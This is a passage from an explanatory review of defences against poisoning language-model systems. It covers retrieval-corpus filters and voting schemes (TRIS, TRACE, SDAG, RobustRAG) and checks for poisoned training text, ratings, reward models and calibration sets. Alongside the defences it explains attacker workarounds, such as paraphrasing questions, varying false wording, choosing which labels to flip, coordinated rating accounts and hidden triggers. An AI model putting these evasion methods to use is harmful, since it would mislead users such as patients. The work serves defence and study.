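TRIS, the defence that Munir and colleagues developed, puts three filters between the retriever and the model:

1. It computes new embeddings with a second model, sorts the passages into clusters and keeps the largest cluster.
2. It discards any passage whose first 20 tokens closely match the question.
3. It has a language model answer the question from memory, then discards passages that strongly contradict this answer without evidence of a genuine update. If the model isn't sure, the passage stays.

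The recommended version always runs the first two filters and uses the third only when they disagree. The researchers tested TRIS against PoisonedRAG with GPT-3.5, using 100 questions from each dataset. They planted five passages per question and retrieved 50:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
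| Correct answers, no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answers under attack, no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

Most of this protection comes from the second filter. Used alone, it cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, while the first filter alone cut it to 33% and the third alone had no effect. Basic PoisonedRAG passages open by repeating the question, and the second filter mainly detects that repetition. It would probably miss an AuthChain document, which doesn't open with a copied question.

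The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows that TRIS is in use but not its settings, and so paraphrases the question. The retriever still returned nearly all the planted passages, and the second filter removed almost none of them. With the first two filters running, the attack succeeded on 32% of questions from Natural Questions and 44% from HotpotQA, compared with 45% and 77% without a defence.

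In that case, the clustering filter did nearly all the filtering, and it wasn't very selective. On Natural Questions it removed about 17 of the 50 passages, including about half of the five planted ones. This implies that it also removed about a third of the genuine passages. Removing 17 passages at random would have discarded about a third of each.

Running the third filter on every question helped much more. On Natural Questions, it cut the paraphrased attack's success rate from 32% to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. This filter relies on what the model already knows, so it can't judge a claim about a drug approved last month. In a small test, it made no judgement on any of ten questions about events after the model's training. The first two filters still removed all 30 planted passages, but the test with paraphrased questions suggests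 that a better-disguised attack would get through.

TRIS also needs plenty of passages to compare. When the retriever returned only five, the attack succeeded 85 to 93% of the time because the clusters were unreliable. With ten or more, the rate was 3 to 4%. The researchers haven't yet tested an attacker who also knows which embedding model or thresholds TRIS uses.

### Tracing which words influence the answer

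Chen and colleagues use repetition as the warning sign. Their detector, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the model towards giving an answer:

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \bigr\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ in the passage $x$, and $y$ is a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}$ measures how much a small change in that embedding would change the probability of the opening. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It then looks for words or phrases that recur across passages. For example, five planted pages about medicine B might all yield "liver failure". As a second check, TRACE repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of $y$, and raises an alarm if influential words still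 recur.

The tests used PoisonedRAG on the same three datasets, with five planted passages per question and five retrieved. In a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on average across three small models and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. A stricter setting lowered the false-alarm rate to about 8% but would miss at least as many attacks.

Even at these rates, TRACE would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 questions retrieved planted passages, TRACE at the balanced setting would catch 88 of them and raise about 13,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 150 would be real.

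Honest sources often repeat each other too, and in 17 cases where at least three genuine passages directly supported the right answer, TRACE's false-alarm rate rose to 39%. The balanced setting requires a phrase to be influential in four passages, so TRACE would probably miss a lone AuthChain document. An attacker who knew about TRACE could also try wording the false answer differently in each passage. Computing the gradients requires access to a model's internal workings, so operators can't run TRACE directly on most commercial models.

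### Keeping passages from influencing each other

If planted passages get through the filters, the operator can still limit their effect on the answer. A language model normally processes all the retrieved passages as one long text. Its internal representation of each token draws on the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. A planted page that comes before a genuine trial report can therefore change how the model represents that report.

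*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents a method, SDAG, that blocks this route. The tokens of one passage can't draw on those of another, but the question and the answer can still draw on every passage. An operator who controls the model's attention can use SDAG without retraining the model. The experiments support both the method and the explanation behind it. When a planted passage could influence the model's representations of genuine passages, the model was less likely to produce the right answer from them.

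The researchers tested SDAG on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, placing PoisonedRAG passages directly among those the model would read. They compared it with RAGDefender, a filter that looks for suspicious similarities between passages. These are the attack success rates for Llama 8B on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, in that order:

| Planted passages | No defence | RAGDefender | SDAG | Both |
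|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 68 / 47 / 41% | 70 / 43 / 33% | 41 / 20 / 17% | 50 / 25 / 17% |
| 1 of 10 | 66 / 41 / 36% | 25 / 22 / 18% | 28 / 11 / 10% | 14 / 11 / 6% |
| 2 of 5 | 77 / 62 / 52% | 32 / 25 / 19% | 63 / 46 / 39% | 28 / 23 / 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 82 / 66 / 55% | 38 / 26 / 20% | 67 / 49 / 43% | 26 / 18 / 14% |

SDAG works best when there is only one planted passage, which gives RAGDefender little similarity to detect. With two or three planted passages, RAGDefender does much better, and combining the two defenses does better still. SDAG limits how passages affect each other, but the answer still draws on all of them, so several passages with the same false claim remain persuasive.

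Fewer successful attacks didn't always mean more correct answers. With one planted passage in five, SDAG cut the attack's success on Natural Questions by 24 points but raised accuracy by only 4, from 33% to 37%. SDAG must have replaced many of the attacker's answers with other wrong ones. It also lowered accuracy without an attack, though brief fine-tuning restored it.

Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG against two attackers who adapt to what they observe. One could read the genuine passages and respond to them in the planted text, and the other could rewrite the planted passage after seeing SDAG's answer. SDAG still did better than ordinary attention against both, but an attacker with many more attempts might find a weakness that did not appear in these tests.

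### Separate answers and a vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG. In its usual form, the model answers the question once for each passage without seeing the others, so each planted passage can corrupt only one answer. The system then combines the answers, which for multiple-choice questions means taking a vote.

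Suppose medicine B doesn't cause liver failure, and seven of the ten passages the retriever returns on the question support that answer. An attacker then gets two planted passages into the ten. At worst, they replace two of the seven, which leaves five votes for the correct answer. If the other three genuine passages don't address the question, the correct answer wins five votes to two. If all three mistakenly support the attacker's claim, the vote is tied five to five.

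In general, if the truth starts with $t$ votes and the falsehood with $f$, the truth is sure to win against $r$ replacements only if

$$t - r > f + r, \quad\text{or}\quad t - f > 2r.$$

With $t = 7$, $f = 0$ and $r = 2$, the lead of 7 is greater than 4, so the truth is safe. With $f = 3$, the lead is exactly 4, which isn't enough.

In a data void, the vote helps the attacker. If B is a new drug, the ten passages might include six planted ones, one accurate report and three irrelevant pages, and the falsehood would win six votes to one. The vote also counts passages instead of authors, so one person with six pages gets six votes. An operator could give each publisher a single vote, but that requires reliable records of who published what, and an attacker can set up several sites.

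Free-text answers are harder to count because two answers can express the same fact in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most common ones. In the default setting for short answers, a word needs to appear in only two of ten answers, so two planted passages could get a false word onto the list. A higher threshold would keep it out but also exclude more correct words. Another version adds up the probabilities of each possible next token across the separate answers.

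Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on about 100 questions per dataset with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. With a small Mistral model, the keyword version cut the success rate of a PoisonedRAG passage from 80% to 15% on RealtimeQA, a dataset about recent news, and from 37% to 12% on Natural Questions. Without an attack, accuracy on RealtimeQA was 71% with the defence and 69% without it. The defence reduced the quality of longer answers more. A grading model scored the model's short biographies 78 out of 100 without the defence and between 63 and 71 with it, depending on the version.

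RobustRAG also comes with a mathematical proof that, for some questions, no single planted passage could make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The proof covered 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions, 31 to 38% of short-answer questions from RealtimeQA and 26 to 36% of those from Natural Questions. The keyword version with Mistral has this guarantee for 38% of RealtimeQA questions and answered 72% correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack, so its accuracy against the best possible attack must lie between these figures.

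The guarantee weakens as more passages are planted and disappears when five of the ten are planted. Xu and colleagues found that few defences are tested against attackers who know how they work. The only notable exceptions they name are RobustRAG and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims across sources and over time.

Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that combine facts from several of them. RobustRAG's original tests didn't cover such questions. Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version of RobustRAG against the PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA, whose questions do require combining facts. Accuracy was 5% in one configuration and 67% in a better-tuned one. The 67% comes from only 30 questions, and the researchers couldn't explain why repeating the first configuration gave 53%, so the results mainly show that the settings matter. In the original speed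 tests, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as an ordinary system.

### Finding the document after a bad answer

An operator can also look for signs of manipulation in the finished answer. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with the report the same agent wrote for the same question without planted text. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89. Pairs of clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80.

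The paper concludes that this kind of check doesn't work. Its comparison exaggerates the problem because the baseline is reports on different questions, which should differ more anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. But a single invented product changes very little of a long report, and an operator normally has no clean version to compare it with.

Tracing usually starts when someone doubts an answer. RAGForensics, one of the two tracing tools in Xu and colleagues' survey, uses a language model to identify the retrieved passages responsible for the suspect answer. The other, *Who Taught the Lie?*, scores each passage's responsibility using signals from both the retrieval and the answer.

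Chen and colleagues compared TRACE with their own implementation of RAGForensics on three small models. RAGForensics detected 85 to 99% of the PoisonedRAG attacks, and TRACE detected 95 to 100%. TRACE was also faster, taking about 1 second per question on two of the models, where RAGForensics took 5 to 9. But they didn't compare the two tools' false-alarm rates, and they ran TRACE at a looser setting than the balanced one, which can only increase its false alarms.

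TRACE can help an investigator by identifying the answer the attacker wanted, and it can do so without a complaint to start from. At the looser setting, it found at least part of that answer in about 90% of attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in over 70% on HotpotQA. If it returned "liver failure", the operator could search the collection for other pages that make the same claim about medicine B.

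An investigator also needs a copy of what the model read, because a web page may have changed since. If the operator kept only the question and the answer, they may be unable to tell which page supplied the claim. A tool like RAGForensics is used only if someone doubts the answer. Deleting the planted page protects later users, but the operator still has to find and warn the people who already received the false answer.

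## How can poisoned training text, ratings and calibration sets be detected?

Developers can find some poisoned data by checking where the data came from, who supplied each rating and whether independent people agree on the labels. Reading through the data to look for it works much less well, because poisoned examples are rare.

Suppose a collection of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, about as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the rate of false flags, the share of flags that are right is

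$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f} \approx \frac{248}{248 + 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.025\%$$

So only about 1 in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Reviewers who spent a minute on each would need over 16,000 hours, and they might not recognise a false page if it was fluently written. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) concludes that having experts screen whole training sets is impractical and prohibitively expensive. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 4 million clean documents.

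Instead of reading the documents the filter flags, a developer could delete them all. This would remove 0.1% of the text and leave two or three poisoned documents, far too few for the trigger attack to work. The low base rate is therefore less of a problem for cleaning a dataset than for finding out whether someone has attacked it.

But cleaning works only if the filter catches 99%. Rai's filter for retrieved text came close to that on hidden instructions, but caught only 0.7% of plain false passages. At that rate, 248 of the 250 documents would stay in. False positives also won't be spread evenly. A filter that looks for false claims about side effects will probably flag many true reports of side effects, so deleting everything it flags could remove real evidence about medicine B.

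### Judging the source instead of the text

A developer can exclude thousands of documents at once by blocking a whole website. Tilde, a Latvian company, did this to keep Russian state propaganda out of a publicly released model, which it trained on 2 trillion tokens covering 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*).

The team first removed text from sites on public and custom blocklists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the team sorted it into 200 topic clusters and deleted the clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

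Deleting by topic removes true and false documents alike, including any by Russians who oppose the war. Bergmanis and colleagues justify this by citing Russian law, which punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people can say about LGBT rights. They argue that Russian text on these subjects therefore mostly gives the state's view, while the other languages in the collection come from countries where people can express a range of views.

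This is a good argument that the unfiltered text was slanted, but it doesn't show that the filtered text is balanced. Whoever runs such a filter decides which subjects to remove, and a government could use the same method to remove criticism of itself. The claim about the other languages is also harder to defend for Turkish. The objection applies less to the sanctioned sites, which the team says it was legally required to exclude.

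The team didn't measure what the filter did to the model's answers. It ran no tests for political bias, and training a second model without the filter would have cost too much. It acknowledges that the model may still produce Russian propaganda and may have lost some cultural nuance. Comparing two small models, one trained with the deleted clusters and one without, would give a first idea of the effect.

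Blocklists miss new websites, as well as comments planted on reputable ones. Removing duplicates helps a little, because it stops a mass-copied article from counting many times. Tilde's program marked a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had appeared before. An attacker could probably get around this by having a language model rewrite each copy.

### Has the page changed since someone approved it?

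Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a page can change after the publisher lists it and before a developer downloads it. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can reveal the change because altering even one character gives a different code. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr suggested to IEEE Spectrum that publishers of image datasets include a hash with each address, so that anyone who downloads the image can check that it is the same one.

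Harmless changes to a web page, such as a corrected typo or a new advert, also make it fail the hash check, so a dataset of web addresses loses usable pages as it ages. The dataset's publisher can avoid this by distributing a stored copy of the text with its hash, if copyright allows.

A hash also can't show that the original was true. An attacker who edits a Wikipedia article minutes before a scheduled copy gets the false version hashed with everything else. Publishers can make this harder by copying pages at random times or leaving out very recent edits.

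### Checking claims against trusted knowledge

Developers can also look for examples that are unusual or that harm the model. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early method that rejects any training example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Running this test separately on a billion documents would be impractical, and a false page about medicine B would hardly affect a general accuracy score. Other methods look for outliers, but a fluent medical article doesn't stand out.

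A more direct approach is to compare claims with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "medicine B treats high blood pressure". Alber and colleagues, who poisoned medical training text, also built a tool that breaks a model's answer into claims of this form and flags those that a biomedical knowledge graph doesn't support. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the tool caught 91.9% of harmful answers and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The review also gives a score of 85.7% that combines these two figures, but that score would fit 80.3% better than 81.3%, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

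The second figure depends on how common harmful answers were in the test. If half the test answers were harmful, the tool must have wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a hospital where only 1% of answers were harmful, about 4% of the tool's flags would be right.

The tool screens answers, not training text. Developers could screen documents the same way before training, but harmful documents would be much rarer still. A knowledge graph also can't distinguish a false claim from a true finding that is too new to be in the graph.

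Attackers can also target the graph. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues studied whether a fake paper written by a language model could corrupt a graph built from the medical literature. If it can, a company promoting medicine B could plant a false claim in both the training text and the graph meant to catch it.

### Auditing the people who rate answers

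Developers usually know more about their raters than about the people who write web pages, because each rating comes from an account or a contractor. The simplest protection is to limit how many ratings one account can contribute. In the earlier example, an attacker added 200 ratings on medicine B to 50 honest ones, supplying 80% of the total. If each account could contribute only five ratings per subject, a single account would supply 5 of 55, or 9%. The attacker would need 40 accounts to contribute all 200, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to open in bulk.

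To find groups of accounts working together, developers can look for pairs that rate the same unusual subjects. Suppose 10 million people each rate replies on 20 subjects, picked at random from 10,000. Two people would share 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 subjects on average. There are about 50 trillion pairs of people, so roughly 380 million pairs would share three subjects by chance, but almost certainly none would share ten.

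Real users tend to rate subjects that interest them. People with the same rare disease may rate many of the same answers, so a shared interest alone is weak evidence of an attack. The accounts are more suspicious if they were also opened on the same day and always agree on the false answer. An attacker willing to wait can avoid even this pattern by having each account rate many unrelated subjects honestly.

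Labels from contractors need different checks. Developers can mix in questions with agreed answers, but these may miss a contractor who lies about only one subject. If 1 in 20 comparisons about medicine B is a check question, a contractor who reverses seven labels has a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of not reversing any check questions. Developers can catch more reversed labels by having a second person label the same comparisons independently, but this costs much more.

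### Looking inside a reward model

A reward model turns preference labels into scores for replies. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used its internal workings to pick out suspicious labels:

1. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the reward model's internal numbers into 16,384 features. Only 64 features can be active at once, which tends to make each one stand for something recognisable, such as insults.
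3. They measured how much more active each feature was in preferred replies than in rejected ones. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32.
4. They scored every comparison by how much safer the preferred reply looked than the rejected one, according to those features.

For step 3, if $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the total activity of feature $i$ in preferred and rejected replies, its score is

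$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ stops features that are rarely active from getting extreme scores.

A comparison with a low score is one where the label favours the reply that looks less safe. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons, trained new reward models on the rest and tested how well they judged safety:

| Comparisons removed | Safety score, 1 billion parameters | Safety score, 3 billion parameters |
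|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 4% at random | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| 4% chosen by the reward model's own scores | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| 4% chosen by SAFER | 94.2 | 96.5 |

SAFER improved both models, but only by 1.6 to 1.9 points. Removing different amounts of randomly chosen comparisons gave the smaller model scores from 91.2 to 93.0, so part of its gain could be due to chance.

The method also gives low scores to some correct labels. In one comparison, a user asked how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The reply labelled as better gave writing advice, while the other refused to help with poisoning, but the comparison got a negative score.

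SAFER hasn't been tested on deliberately poisoned data. The low-scoring comparisons were already in public datasets. A proper test would reverse a known set of labels, train the reward model on them and count how many of the reversed labels SAFER finds. The published example features cover topics such as privacy, stereotypes, insults and hacking, so they probably wouldn't expose a false claim about medicine B written in polite, neutral language.

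An attacker with access to the data could use the same scores to choose which labels to reverse. When the researchers reversed the highest-scoring 5%, the smaller model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, but its score for ordinary chat rose slightly, so a developer who tested only chat quality would have missed the damage. Reversing 5% at random did not harm safety.

Developers who know what kind of bias to expect can try to train a model to avoid it. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to show a known bias whenever a special marker appeared. They then used this behaviour as an example to avoid during preference training. With 5% of the data biased towards harmful replies, the model's average harmfulness score was 2.54, compared with 3.51 after ordinary DPO. But the method needs sample data for each bias, so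 it can't correct a slant towards medicine B that nobody suspects.

### Calibration sets held by different people

False calibration labels don't affect the model's accuracy, and a developer who measures calibration with the same labels will see nothing wrong. To find them, the developer needs labels from someone the attacker doesn't control. For example, a hospital could buy one calibration set from a contractor and have its own pharmacists label another to compare with it.

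Suppose each set contains 100 answers about medicine B, all given at 90% confidence, and 90 are marked right in the contractor's set but only 75 in the pharmacists' set. If both sets were sampled and marked honestly from the same pool of answers, a gap this large would appear in only about 1 comparison in 200. With 20 answers in each set, a gap of 15 percentage points would appear in about 1 in 5.

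A hospital that compared 200 subjects would expect one such gap by chance, so it should collect new examples before accusing anyone. It could also have the pharmacists relabel some of the contractor's examples without seeing the original labels. If 15 of 100 labels were false, relabelling ten at random would find at least one false label 82% of the time, and the hospital and the contractor could then check that answer directly.

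These comparisons have to be made for each subject, because the overall ECE can stay near zero while one subject is badly miscalibrated, as in the earlier example of a 30-point gap on medicine B. It helps to report average confidence minus accuracy for each subject, since a positive difference means the system is overconfident.

Small groups of answers can look miscalibrated purely by chance. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 20 answers at 90% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 90% by about 5 points on average. Someone also has to choose which groups to check, and an attack on answers about medicine B for patients over 80 could disappear in the average for medicine B as a whole.

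After launch, the hospital can check a random sample of the answers that its confidence rule lets through. In the earlier example of the 80% rule, 5% of those answers were wrong before the attack and 12% afterwards. A sample of 200 would contain about 10 errors before and 24 after, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This check works even if the whole calibration set is corrupt, as long as the people checking the sample are honest. The certified conformal methods described earlier limit the damage from a few bad examples but don't identify them.

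### Testing a finished model

A hospital that buys a finished model may not be able to see any of its training data, so it has to look for signs of poisoning in the model's answers. For example, it can ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they name medicine A or medicine B. Suppose it asks 200 pairs and the model warns about liver damage only for B in 30 pairs and only for A in 10. If the model treated the two medicines alike, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1 time in 500.

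B may really be riskier, which would justify the difference. The hospital therefore needs other answers to compare with the model's, such as a pharmacist's or those of a version of the model from before the suspect data existed. It should also ask the questions in different forms, since Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to find damage that had not appeared in answers to direct questions.

Tests have to cover the affected fact to detect a targeted attack. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights (its internal numbers). They confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts, while performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The researchers edited the model directly instead of poisoning its data, but both methods cause the same problem for testers. According to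 NIST, poisoning attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in standard performance measures, while targeted ones change only a few cases.

Searching for a hidden trigger is harder. TildeOpen's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so a tester could try each one alone as a trigger, but there are about 17 billion ordered pairs and more than 2,000 trillion sequences of three. Programs can narrow the search by looking for text that pushes the model towards the same bad output on many unrelated prompts, but the tester has to guess what that output is. A slight preference for medicine B is harder to recognise than gibberish. If the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, the tester can't find it by listing strings.

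If a model gives no bad answers to 30,000 varied test questions, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate of bad answers to similar questions is below about 1 in 10,000. A service that answers 100 million such questions a day could still give up to 10,000 bad answers daily. The test doesn't show how often the model answers badly when questions are unlike those tested, such as ones containing a trigger the tester never thought of.

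### What official guidance asks for

NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary, recommends cleaning training data and then protecting the cleaned version with records of its origin and checks that nobody has changed it. It also describes training methods that reduce the influence of bad examples, such as combining the votes of several models.

On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on securing AI data. Its intended readers include defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). It covers three risks in depth: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, which is a change in incoming data over time (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The full text,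 available from the FBI, covers supply chain risks from the planning stage onwards.

The guidance recommends that organisations authenticate their sources, verify their vendors and screen data for malicious or inaccurate material, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the guidance also recommends digitally signing original datasets and every later revision. A signature would reveal that someone had altered a stored calibration set, but not that a contractor had entered a wrong label before the set was signed. Screening for inaccurate material also runs into the base-rate problem.

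Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Systems that keep learning after release must also be built to limit the risk that their biased outputs feed into later training. The article doesn't mention calibration sets, but its general requirement that systems resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs could cover the poisoning of those sets.

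These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so even after those dates Article 15 may not protect someone who asks one about medicines A and B.
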